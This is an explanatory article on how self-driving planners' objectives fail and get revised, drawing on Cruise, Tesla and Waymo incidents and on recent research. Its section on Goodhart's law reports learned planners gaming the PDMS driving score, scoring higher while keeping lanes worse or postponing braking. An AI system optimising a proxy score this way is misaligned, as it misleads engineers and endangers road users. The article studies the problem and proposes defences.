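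The taxi was pulling over to the kerb, a safety manoeuvre that Cruise's software carried out after certain collisions. This makes sense after a scrape along the side, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to others. Here the taxi didn't need to pull over because it was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the planner was using an incorrect estimate of its location.

Exponent established that the wrong classification, the location error and the pull-over occurred, but whether Cruise chose the wrong objective is a matter of judgement. The same rules might have kept the taxi in place if the classification had been correct, so one can blame perception alone. But the software had been tracking a person directly in front of the car and lost track of her on impact. A safer rule would keep the car still until the software or a remote operator had established where she was. This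 would leave some cars blocking a lane after harmless bumps, which seems a minor drawback.

Exponent's findings describe separate steps for tracking road users, classifying a collision and choosing a response, so at least this part of the system was modular. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. Cruise later dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce, according to Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from Exponent's report and a parallel legal review.

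### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla gave its Full Self-Driving (FSD) test software a function that let cars roll through some stop signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car could do this only if the driver had switched the function on, the car was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour with a clear enough view, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The junction also had to have stop signs on every approach and a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less on every road into it. Otherwise, the car came to a complete stop.

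In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled a function that let them roll through stop signs. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). But rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most US states, according to Motor Authority.

Musk's claim is reasonable if the detections are correct. From 5.6 miles per hour, a car braking hard stops within half a metre. But the function relied on the detector at the point where a full stop protects against the detector's mistakes. A car that always stops gives an undetected cyclist time to cross and gives the cameras more time to detect her.

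Tesla's filing gives no reason for the function. Tesla probably added it because many human drivers do the same, and a full stop at an empty junction feels fussy. The list of conditions shows that the function was designed deliberately, and Tesla introduced it before switching to an end-to-end system, so it was not a behavior that a network learned from recordings.

The problem continued after Tesla removed the function. In February 2023, the company recalled all 362,758 cars with the software because it could behave unsafely around junctions. According to Fortune (2023), the software could fail to stop completely or drive straight on from a turn-only lane, and it didn't always follow speed limits.

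In October 2025, NHTSA opened a further investigation into Tesla's FSD after dozens of reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. The agency also set out to examine how the software behaves at railway crossings. By then FSD was using an end-to-end network. Opening an investigation does not establish a cause, and several possible causes would look the same from outside the car. The network may have failed to recognise the signal or linked it to the wrong lane. It may have copied drivers who ran the light, or training may have rewarded progress too strongly.

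### Waymo and stopped school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, and drivers must generally wait until the arm retracts. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to wait. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

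In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes an unusually clear conflict between two objectives. Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In some cases, the car stopped or began to stop for a school bus, but the software then calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

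These features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. According to Waymo, the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Testing the new predictions on their own might not have revealed the problem, because the harm came from how the planner used them.

In November, Waymo updated its software so that its cars no longer put avoiding blocking another vehicle ahead of staying stopped for a school bus. In effect, the update ranked one rule above another, as a rulebook does. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, but those figures understate the seriousness of the behaviour the Austin school district had recorded. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes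 one case in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

The violations continued after the update. By late January 2026, Austin had counted 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had counted nine, as Blad reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January. The software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The planner depended on an intermediate output, and a person had supplied the wrong value for it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

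Five human drivers passed the same bus. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that violations by human drivers around Austin's school buses once exceeded 10,000 a year. Recordings of ordinary traffic would therefore contain many bad examples for an imitation learner. No investigator has said that such examples influenced Waymo's cars.

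On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update had fixed the defect. Claims Journal reports that most of the incidents occurred after the update. NHTSA has not published their causes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026).

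It's also unclear how much of this failure is due to end-to-end training. Waymo has disclosed that a model trained end to end controls its fleet, but it didn't specify in its recall filing whether the features for priority vehicles were learned or written by hand.

### Seeing the hazard and driving on

Two other Waymo recalls from 2026 concern hazards on faster roads. In one case, on 20 April, an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to drive through, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Because the software had detected the water, more accurate detection would not have fixed this response. Waymo gave no cause, and its first remedy was to keep cars out of places and weather in which such roads might flood.

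The second recall followed more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other motorway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The first would be a conflict between objectives and the second a failure of perception, but Waymo's wording doesn't establish how much each contributed.

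A crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 raises the separate question of how cautiously a car should drive before a hazard appears. A child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. According to Blad, Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Using its own model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour.

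NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been driving differently near a school at drop-off time. Small differences in speed matter a great deal because braking distance depends on the square of the speed. If Waymo's figures are right, the car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it reached her. Since 17² − 6² is 253, or about 16², the same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at just under 16 miles per hour. For a planner trained to make progress, the extra mile per hour adds almost nothing. NHTSA has not published a finding, so it is not yet clear whether the speed was a mistake.

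### Objectives outside their usual conditions

Most of the objectives in these cases were sensible in the situations their designers had in mind:

| Intermediate objective | Where it makes sense | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict movement from an object's label | A cyclist riding along a lane | A woman pushing a bicycle across the road |
| Check a hazard before braking hard | A false alarm with traffic close behind | A real pedestrian 22 metres ahead |
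| Pull over after a collision | A scrape along the side | A person under the car |
| Avoid blocking buses | A bus that wants to pull out | A school bus with its stop arm extended |

Tesla's rolling stop doesn't fit this pattern. Its designers carefully specified the conditions for it, and it could break the law even when it worked as they intended.

End-to-end training could remove some of these weaknesses. A planner that receives features can use an object's movement without first assigning the object a single label. An occupancy network that predicts how filled cells move, as Tesla's did in 2023, could also follow the woman in Tempe without classifying her as a cyclist or not. With either approach, a change of label would no longer erase her path, though the prediction could still be wrong.

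It would help much less with the pull-over. Human drivers almost never move off with someone trapped under the car, and they almost never record the moments after they have hit a person, so a network that imitates them has almost no examples of what to do. Reinforcement learning could supply examples only if the simulator included a person under the car whom most of the car's sensors can't detect.

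End-to-end driving also still involves a trade-off between late braking and false braking. Uber's engineers could find their jerk limit in the design and raise it from 5 to 20. In an end-to-end planner, the equivalent limit may exist only as a tendency the network learned from its recordings and rewards, so engineers have to measure it by testing the car. End-to-end training can most clearly make things worse when the network learns bad habits. Tesla could switch off its rolling stop because it was a separate function, but engineers can't simply switch off the same habit in a network that learned it from thousands of drivers.

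## How can the objectives be revised as driving experience comes in?

Uber raised its jerk limit after a death, and Waymo changed the order of two rules after its cars had driven past stopped school buses. To correct an objective sooner, engineers need to know its purpose and have evidence of whether it serves that purpose.

### What is a smooth ride worth?

People want a smooth ride partly for its own sake, since jolts are unpleasant, and partly for its effects. For example, a car that slows gradually gives the driver behind more time to react. Only the second reason applies when a robotaxi has no passengers and is on its way to its next pickup. But a planner trained with a fixed penalty on harsh braking will brake just as gently when the car is empty.

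Suppose a planner chooses the action with the lowest value of

cost = w · discomfort + p · H

where p is the probability of a collision, H is the harm it would do, and w is the weight that engineers give to discomfort. Hard braking has a discomfort of 1, carrying on has a discomfort of 0, and braking lowers p by 0.001. Braking therefore adds w to the cost and removes 0.001 · H, so the planner brakes only if w is below 0.001 · H. If H is 1,000, w has to be below 1. If engineers set w to 2, the car carries on, and it brakes hard only when that lowers p by more than 0.002.

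Training can't correct this mistake, because the planner only gets better at minimising the cost it has. Letting the training program adjust w as well wouldn't help, since a smaller w never raises the cost and the program would push it to zero. The wrong weight stays in place until somebody compares it with what happens on the road.

That comparison can take a long time. Suppose the car meets such a moment once every 1,000 miles, so that failing to brake causes one extra collision per million miles. If the car otherwise crashes as often as human drivers do, about 1.9 reported crashes per million miles according to Kalra and Paddock, its rate rises to about 2.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, engineers would have to drive each version about 38 million miles, but they would notice the smoother ride on the first day. They can get an earlier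 warning of the collisions from near misses.

A collision also doesn't show that w was too high. The planner may have wrongly estimated that braking would lower p by only 0.0001. With H at 1,000, it would then not have braked even with a reasonable w of 0.5. Cutting w below 0.1 would fix this case, but the car would then also brake hard for risks that really are that small. Engineers have to check the recorded estimate of p before they change the weight.

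Engineers currently revise the objectives between training runs, then retrain the system and test the new version. The car does not revise them as it drives. Some engineers change the reward partway through training, but they plan this in advance. In *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026), for example, the planner trains first on PDMS and then on a reward based on safety and on how close its path ends to the human's endpoint.

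### Rewarding distance between takeovers

One of the simplest signals is a supervising driver taking over when the car drives badly. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car on this signal at Wayve. The reward was forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward was roughly the distance driven before a takeover. The network received a camera image, the car's speed and its steering angle, but no map, lane labels or human driving to imitate.

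The team tested the car on a 250-metre stretch of private road, at no more than 10 kilometres per hour:

| Controller | Training attempts | Training time | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight at constant speed | None | None | 11 |
| Learns from camera images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learns from compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

These are the best results for each method, and the team had already tuned the training settings in a simulator. The compressed images came from a second network that learned to reduce each image to a short list of numbers and rebuild it. Rebuilding the image is an intermediate target, and with it the car needed less than a third as many attempts as without it.

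Takeovers are an imperfect measure of bad driving. Safety drivers sometimes took control for other reasons, such as another driver wanting to use the road, so the team added an "undo" command that restored the network to its state before the attempt. It is harder to correct for bad driving that the safety driver fails to interrupt. In Tempe, Uber's operator was looking down towards her phone, so a reward based on takeovers would have counted most of the car's approach to the pedestrian as good driving.

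Kendall and colleagues warn that a car could get more reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain. They also expect the training signal from takeovers to weaken as the car improves. The car that drove straight needed a takeover every 23 metres. At an average of 25 miles per hour, a car that needs one every 10,000 miles drives for 400 hours between takeovers. If it plans ten times a second, it makes over 14 million plans in that time.

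More recent work shows the approach is still useful on real vehicles. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a vehicle at first behaved almost randomly and needed frequent takeovers, but after 80,000 training steps it completed its route without one. However, such experiments cover early learning, when mistakes are common and a person can catch them.

### Training on simulated collisions

In a simulator, the car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. The difficulty is that the planner learns only what the reward includes. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, addressed this at Waymo and Google by combining a simple safety reward with imitation:

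objective = expected total reward + λ · log-probability of the human drivers' actions

The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. A penalty starts when the car comes within a metre of another road user and rises to 1 at contact. A similar penalty starts one metre inside the road edge and rises to 2 at one metre outside it. The team left everything else, including manners and most traffic rules, to imitation. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and the planner received the recorded positions of other road users instead of camera images.

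They compared four ways of training on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. A failure is a ten-second test with at least one collision or departure from the road:

| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of tests | Failures, all tests | Progress compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
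| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reinforcement learning and imitation | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Combining imitation with reinforcement learning reduced failures in the hardest tests by 38% compared with the better imitation method, but the combination did slightly worse across all tests and made less progress. Reinforcement learning alone produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration, which the reward did not penalise.

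The team also examined 40 failures from each of two planners. Seven of the combined planner's failures came from moving into another lane, which the reward didn't penalize. The better imitation method had no failures of this kind. Another 15 of the combined planner's failures occurred when replayed cars, which can't brake, hit its car after it left the human's path. In a separate test, a small reward for progress helped the planner get much further without a major loss of safety, while a large one made it worse. The team tried several weights after seeing that progress had fallen, which is a good example of revising an objective from results.

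*RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a planner that uses camera images. The team reconstructed 4,305 risky moments from recorded drives as 3D scenes made of Gaussians, the soft blobs that GaussianAD also uses, and kept 337 scenes for testing. The planner first learned perception from labels, then imitated human drivers. In the last stage, the team froze the perception layers and alternated between reinforcement learning and imitation. The reward penalized hitting moving objects, hitting fixed objects, straying too far from the human's path and pointing too far from that path's direction.

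| Reinforcement steps per imitation step | Scenes with a collision | Forward jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 3.9 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement only | 14.3% | 4.2 |

At the best ratio of imitation to reinforcement learning, the planner collided in about 30 test scenes, compared with 77 for imitation only, while jerk rose by 14%. Engineers who chose a version by jerk alone would have kept imitation only. More jerk didn't always come with fewer collisions, though, since doubling the amount of reinforcement learning from there raised both.

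Removing any one of the four penalties led to more collisions. Without the penalty for straying from the human's path, the planner collided in about 51 scenes. Staying near that path is only a proxy for good driving, but here it seems to have helped the planner avoid crashes.

Other traffic in RAD's scenes replays recorded movements, so it can't react to the planner's car. If a recorded car hits the planner's car from behind, training pushes the planner towards accelerating. That may be right on a motorway, but it could teach the planner to avoid braking where a real driver behind would have slowed down. Gao and colleagues say that their simulator doesn't yet render pedestrians well, so the results are weaker evidence about pedestrian safety than about avoiding cars.

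Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldRFT*, used an even simpler reward, which is −1 if a planned path hits another road user and 0 otherwise. Their planner first learns from predicted future scenes, as World4Drive's does, and then trains on this reward. For each scene, the program samples a group of paths, subtracts the group's average reward from each path's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight paths collide, those two score −1.73 and the other six score 0.58. Training makes the first two less likely and the others more likely, while another term keeps the planner close to its earlier behaviour. If none of the eight collides, the rewards are all equal and the comparison provides no information.

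On nuScenes, this last stage reduced the average collision rate from 0.15% to 0.05%, while the path error rose from 0.47 to 0.48 metres. At three seconds ahead, the collision rate fell from 0.23% to 0.16%, or from about 14 collisions to 10 in 6,019 frames. On NAVSIM, the PDMS rose from 87.0 to 87.8. Yang and colleagues call the gains systematic, but both tests score only single plans.

### Asking people which path is better

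Some mistakes never appear as takeovers or collisions. A plan can be safe and still annoy people nearby, or leave the road for a good reason. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of such choices for a Waymo dataset of 4,021 short drives. They used software and then human reviewers to select rare situations, which made up about 0.03% of the driving they searched.

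For each selected moment, expert raters scored three possible five-second paths from 0 to 10, and at least one had to score above 6. The resulting Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a planner's path matches the paths the raters preferred. Suppose a scooter falls into the road. Raters might give 8 to stopping in the lane, 7 to moving partly onto the verge and 1 to carrying on. If the recorded driver stopped, imitation error penalises the move onto the verge heavily, and PDMS may give it zero for leaving the drivable area, even though the raters scored it almost as high as stopping.

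Xu and colleagues also point out that a simulator can't easily calculate the time to collision with a flock of birds, and that comfort should matter less in an emergency. However, raters judge proposed paths, so their scores don't show what would have happened next. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the new score as a complement to distance from the human path.

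Preference learning goes a step further and trains a reward from such judgements. In its usual form, people see two paths, A and B, and choose one. A network gives each path a reward r, and training fits these rewards to the choices through

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the network's score for A, r_A, is 2 higher than its score for B, r_B, it predicts that 88% of people will choose A. If most people choose B, training lowers r_A and raises r_B.

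In principle, engineers could use the same method to estimate the smoothness weight, w. If people are evenly split between hard braking and carrying on when braking lowers p by 0.0005, then their w is 0.0005 · H. But people watching a video can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision from a 1 in 10,000 chance, so their preferences are much better evidence about comfort and courtesy than about rare dangers.

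Passenger ratings have the same bias, and they also leave out everyone outside the car. But they arrive quickly. If ratings typically vary by about one star, engineers need about 6,300 trips with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 stars. At five miles a trip, that is about 32,000 miles, compared with the 38 million needed to detect the extra collisions in the braking example. A company that adjusts its weights as evidence comes in will hear complaints about hard braking long before it can measure the collisions that braking prevented. It could have good reasons each time it raises w and still make its cars more dangerous.

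### Waymo's two loops

*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how Waymo combines several of these signals. In an inner loop, the driving system learns by reinforcement in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions. In an outer loop, a second system, the critic, searches records of driverless trips on real roads for poor driving. Waymo generates better alternatives to what it finds and trains the driving system on them. The simulator and critic test the result, and Waymo releases the new version only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

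This addresses two problems with passenger ratings, because the critic can identify the moment that went wrong and account for people outside the car. It also gives engineers examples of what the car should have done. Waymo says its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manually driven data, so these loops have plenty of data to use.

This account comes from the company and does not report how often the critic misses bad driving. The driving system, simulator and critic also derive from one large model, so if that model misinterprets a scene, the driving system may make a mistake that the critic fails to recognise. Nobody has published a test of this, but the possibility is a good reason to want evidence from other sources.

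In the school bus case, such evidence came from media reports and the schools' own counts. Waymo hasn't said whether its critic had flagged the violations earlier. Either the critic missed them, or it found them and the correction was too slow or incomplete.

### Higher scores and worse driving

Engineers often train a planner on a driving score, or use the score to choose among its plans. But a score that ranks ordinary planners well can become unreliable once planners optimise it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared released planners before and after such optimisation. These are some of their results on NAVSIM's navtest scenes, with scores out of 100:

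| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Jitter in the planned heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 86.3 → 90.5 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The first three scored higher after reinforcement learning but kept to their lanes less well and planned more erratic paths. NoRD improved on all three measures, but it started from a much lower score. It also chooses from a fixed set of human-derived paths, which may limit how strangely it can drive. Optimising a score therefore doesn't always make the driving worse, but the score rose in all four cases, so it isn't enough to tell NoRD from the others.

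The team then looked for the gaps that allow this. PDMS gives no weight to driving direction, so they built 42 pairs of paths that differed mainly in whether the car drove in the correct direction. The wrong-way paths ran an average of 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was about 0.002 points out of 100. Comfort does have a weight, but planners failed the comfort test in only 0.14% of cases.

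The simulator also hides differences in how smooth the plans are. Its controller steers the car towards the planned path and smooths out sudden changes, so the scored movement is smoother than the plan. When the researchers removed 70% or more of the jitter in DiffusionDrive's plans, the average PDMS changed by less than one point.

To test whether this matters, Zhu and colleagues let the planners drive in a closed-loop simulator for four seconds, with a new plan every half second. In one version, a controller followed the plans. In the other, the car moved exactly as planned. The scores below are from before and after optimisation:

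| Planner | With the controller | Exactly as planned |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD, which searches for high-scoring plans | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Optimisation improved ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive in one simulator but made them much worse in the other. When the car moved exactly as planned, optimisation increased the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 26 to 111 out of 288. With the controller, optimisation reduced the number from 66 to 27.

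Qwen-Drive's individual plans often looked cautious. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, about 83% of its plans after optimisation included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car followed only the first half second of each plan before it received a new one. The new plan usually increased speed at the moment when the old one would have reduced it, so the braking was repeatedly postponed.

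A real car also has a controller, so its behaviour won't match the second simulator. The experiment shows that these gains depend more than anyone would expect on details of the simulator, but it doesn't establish which planner would be safer on a road.

The same group found a similar reversal when they adapted a released planner to a new vehicle, using 13.2 kilometres of city driving that the vehicle had recorded (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the Benchmark*). After further imitation learning and then reinforcement learning on a trajectory score, the planner's open-loop score rose from 69.8 to 80.9. In closed-loop tests, however, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

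They trace the problem to the reward, which covers the whole plan although the car drives only the first part. If that part is slightly too fast, the whole-plan score hardly changes, but the car repeats the error with each new plan. Their remedy is to run several plans in sequence during training and score the movement that results. They also compare the change in speed at the start of each plan with the range seen in human driving under similar conditions:

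reward = score of the driven path · (α + (1 − α) · human match)

The human match is 1 if the change is no more than 1 metre per second outside the human range, falls to 0 at 2 metres per second outside it, and is always 0 if the driven part is unsafe. With α at 0.5, a plan that starts far too fast would lose half its reward. This raised the success rate to 95.2%. The closed-loop tests used a video simulator, so the same improvement has not yet been shown on the road.

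### Making a score harder to exploit

The first defence is to keep some measures out of training. Measuring lane keeping and jitter exposed ReCogDrive's problem because PDMS includes neither. For similar reasons, Waymo hides its raters' scores for the test drives in its dataset. A measure becomes much less useful for this once engineers use it to choose between versions, because they tend to keep versions that happen to score well on it. Engineers therefore need to replace such measures from time to time.

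Adding the missing measures to the reward helps to a limited extent. EPDMS includes several of them. On the navhard scenes, Qwen-Drive's EPDMS rose only from 30.3 to 30.6 after reinforcement learning. Its pass rate for extended comfort in the original scenes fell from 81% to 34%, but gains in staying on the road and making progress offset this loss in the overall score. The planner ZTRS trains directly on these measures. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), it scored 72.0 on EPDMS with safety rewards alone and 82.4 with a progress reward as well. Part of that gain was to be expected, because EPDMS itself rewards progress.

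A hard constraint prevents such trade-offs for the things it covers. In its second stage, *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* uses the reward

reward = safe · (no-collision score + drivable-area score + closeness to the human's endpoint)

where safe is 1 or 0. An unsafe path earns nothing, however well it ends. Engineers can also limit the average collision rate and have the training program raise the collision weight for as long as the planner exceeds the limit. The program then adjusts a weight by itself, but people still choose the limit. And a constraint can't protect what it leaves out. PDMS already gives zero to any plan that leaves the road, which did nothing to stop planners from driving the wrong way on it. Lu and colleagues left safety constraints of this kind to future work.

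Engineers can also require several critics to approve a plan. Suppose 1,000 of a planner's possible paths are dangerous and a critic wrongly approves 1% of them. A planner that searches for high scores then has ten dangerous paths to choose from. With three critics whose mistakes are unrelated, the expected number falls to 0.001. If all three make the same mistakes, it stays at ten. So the critics should differ in their training data and, where possible, in their method. For example, engineers could combine a learned critic, written rules and human review of a sample of plans.

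Another option is to limit how far the planner can search. Zhu and colleagues found that the TOAD plan with the highest predicted score tended to follow the driving direction less well. TOAD's normal selection rule penalizes discomfort and moving too far from the original plan, and the plans it chose late in the search followed the direction better.

### Reweight, replace or drop?

Engineers can work through these checks in order when an objective seems to be doing harm:

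1. State what the objective is for and choose an outcome to judge it by that is not part of training. For smoothness, this could be motion sickness among passengers and near misses with the cars behind.
2. Find trips where the objective and the outcome disagree, such as smooth trips with a near miss. Include evidence from people outside the company and outside the car.
3. Replay those moments with the correct positions of other road users. If the planner now chooses well, the perception or prediction was wrong, and engineers should fix that before they touch the objective.
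4. If the planner still chooses badly, check whether the objective gives a worse value to the bad plan than to a good one. If it doesn't, no weight will help, and engineers need to replace it. PDMS's blindness to driving direction is one example. A comfort test that almost every plan passes is another.
5. If the objective does separate the plans, retrain with several different weights, including zero, and repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. Reweight if another value improves the outcome without making collisions or other serious failures more common.
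6. Drop the objective only if the version with a weight of zero does as well in closed-loop tests, in rare situations as well as common ones. PARA-Drive seemed to do better without its map target until its developers counted how often it left its lane.
7. Repeat the tests with a different controller or simulator. A gain that reverses, as Qwen-Drive's did, is not yet a reason to change the car.
8. Release the new version to a small part of the fleet first, and decide in advance which result would lead to its withdrawal. For a lower smoothness weight, that might be a rise in near misses from behind, but not a small fall in passenger ratings, which engineers should expect when the car brakes harder.

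## Should intermediate outputs be kept so that people and software can check the system?

Engineers can tell whether a driving error came from a bad objective or a failure to detect a pedestrian only if the system records whether it detected the pedestrian. A company might therefore keep a pedestrian-detection head running in the car even if the head didn't improve training. It could also train with the head and then switch it off in the car, as PARA-Drive's design allows.

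An intermediate output helps an engineer understand why the planner chose a path only if the planner used that output. A separate safety program that rejects dangerous paths only needs the output to be accurate. The program is even more useful if the planner chose its path without that output, because a single mistake is then less likely to affect both the path and the safety check.

### What the companies argue

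Waymo described its architecture in December 2025. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data and reacts quickly. A slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text), trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a physically clear lane. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do, produces a map and generates the car's path. These parts exchange learned features, and training errors pass back through all of them. The system also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements in explicit form. Waymo uses these outputs to check paths in the car, run simulations efficiently, and calculate rewards and feedback for training.

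Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, acting as a "hard backstop". Waymo argues that people have little reason to trust a network that turns pixels directly into steering, because they can't easily understand how it reaches its decisions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. He gives no figures, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its head start.

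In the same August post, however, Waymo dismisses the classical design's collection of many small detectors as "modular spaghetti" and recommends a few large models that learn from data what is relevant. Waymo's Dolgov told Understanding AI that a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. With separate components, engineers who know what a scene contains can test whether the sensor fusion encoder found it all.

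Tesla's best argument, made by Elluswamy, is that hand-designed interfaces between perception and planning lose information. A planner that receives only boxes can't recover a pedestrian's gaze or the depth of a puddle. In a remark quoted by Understanding AI, he also concedes that Tesla used to prefer modules because they were "so much easier to debug". Tesla's network can still produce intermediate outputs, such as occupancy, road users, lanes and short explanations in words. The planner doesn't depend on these outputs for its access to the images, so it loses no information. But this arrangement doesn't guarantee that the planner uses these outputs.

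Wayve argues that networks adapt more easily to new cities and conditions when they learn their own representations. But the company's published diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and in 2024 it wrote about training an "Emergency Reflex" in simulation, possibly with extra sensors. Understanding AI found no details of how the subsystem works, and suspects that Wayve and Tesla play down how modular their systems are because investors like the idea of a single network.

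Mobileye, which Shashua co-founded, is the strongest advocate of explicit structure. He and Shalev-Shwartz argued in 2024 for "compound AI systems", which combine learned networks with engineered parts. One of their reasons is that a network trained on human driving has trouble distinguishing common mistakes, such as rolling stops, from correct but rare behaviour. Mobileye has also developed two perception systems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar, so that both are unlikely to miss the same object.

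### A rule that needs a list of objects

Mobileye's best-known contribution to checking is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It defines the smallest safe distance behind another car going the same way:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the next gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, d_min is zero. Whenever the gap falls below d_min, the rear car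 must respond by braking at b_min or harder.

Suppose both cars travel at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8. The minimum distance is then 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 metres. If engineers assume that the rear car will also brake at 8, the distance falls to about 10 metres. The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose the braking rates, and that choice matters as much as the choice of weights in a driving score.

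RSS needs the position and speed of the car in front, so it can't check a system that outputs only a path unless another system supplies them. Errors in those values carry over into the check. Depth estimates from Abualhanud and Mehltretter's camera network were off by 18.5% on average. An overestimate of that size makes a real gap of 22 metres appear as 26, so it passes the check. Lidar makes such errors much smaller. The 2017 paper adds rules for sideways distance, right of way and hidden road users, but a flooded road or a school bus's stop arm needs its own rule.

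### Hazards the system detected and hit anyway

A side output can be correct even when the planner chooses a path that is incompatible with it. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) tested UniAD and VAD in closed loop in a photorealistic simulator, in scenarios where another vehicle puts the car in danger. In the head-on scenarios, the two planners crashed 98% to 99% of the time and hardly reacted. With stationary obstacles, a very simple rule that used the same networks' detections avoided almost every collision. The networks had detected the obstacles, but their planners had not learned to avoid them. Using the detections to correct the planned paths also helped a great deal with stationary obstacles, but much less with oncoming cars.

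*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a similar case, in which UniAD located a road user approaching from the side but still planned to go straight.

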